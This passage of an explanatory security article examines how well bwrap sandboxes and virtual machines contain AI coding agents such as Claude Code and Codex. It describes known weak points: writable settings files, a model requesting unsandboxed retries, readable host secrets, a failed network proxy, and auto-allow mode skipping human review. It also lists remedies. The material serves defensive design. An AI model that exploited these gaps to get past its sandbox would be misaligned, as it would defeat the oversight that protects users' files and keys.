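For users who need stronger isolation, Anthropic recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel controls the virtual machine but needs a second flaw to reach the host. Anthropic suggests cloud machines, ordinary local virtual machines or microVMs, small virtual machines such as Firecracker. It uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, whose users often cannot judge whether a shell command is safe.

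Virtual machines take longer to start and are harder to observe. Companies asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machines, and Anthropic said the isolation also blocked that software. For now, Anthropic instead provides a log that administrators can retrieve afterwards.

Anthropic's own incidents suggest that agents' sandboxes usually fail somewhere other than the kernel. Anthropic describes the established components of its products, including seccomp and the virtual machine software, as dependable, but the network proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's account of flaws it knows about, and a kernel attack might go unnoticed. Still, the three reports about settings files and the unenforced network rule also concerned the caller.

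### Damage that a partial sandbox still limits

Although many of these assumptions fail, bwrap is still useful for agents, because the alternative for most users is a command that runs with their full access after a prompt they will probably approve. Even the default layout stops a command from deleting Ann's home directory or rewriting her shell startup files, and the network restriction stops it from contacting arbitrary servers. These protections apply whether the cause was an attacker, a confused model or Ann herself.

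When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it overstated the protection, writing that even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated" and cannot affect the user's overall security. Anthropic now writes in its documentation that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk, which fits the evidence better.

A partial sandbox can also do harm if people rely on it too much. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, so nobody reviews a command that alters a build script or reads a key. Users who approved nearly every prompt were not looking closely before either, so the loss of review is probably smaller than the drop in prompts. The loss is largest for careful users, who can keep both the prompts and the sandbox.

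The damage a command can still do depends on which files the sandbox mounts as writable. Codex keeps all of `.git` read-only, so a destructive command can ruin the project's files but not the history in `.git`, and Ann can restore what she had committed. Claude Code leaves most of `.git` writable so that `git commit` works, so a command could damage the history too. A copy of the repository on another machine protects against the damage in either case.

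The verdicts below are inferences from how Flatpak and the agents work, not findings by their developers.

| Flatpak's assumption | Verdict for agents | Main reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller and its policy are outside the sandbox | Holds in part | Settings may be in the writable project, and the model can request unsandboxed runs | Read-only settings, no project settings before the user trusts the folder, no unsandboxed retries |
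| The sandbox starts empty and gains a fixed runtime | Fails by default | Commands can read most of the host, including secrets | Hide the home directory, or start from an empty tree with selected system paths |
| The user grants files one by one | Fails | The user grants a whole project, and its files later run outside the sandbox | Read-only hooks, review of all changes including ignored files |
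| Setup happens once, over installed files | Fails | The agent rebuilds the sandbox over files that earlier commands wrote | bwrap 0.12.0 or later, links resolved before path checks |
| Permissions are declared in advance | Fails | Nobody knows the commands beforehand | Narrow requests at run time for one host, path or command |
| The sandbox can forbid further sandboxes | Holds for some projects | Browsers and other tools build their own sandboxes | Allow nesting where needed, or use an outer container |
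| The kernel is shared and trusted | Holds, somewhat more weakly | Commands can include newly written code, and filters may block less | A virtual machine for work that needs a separate kernel |
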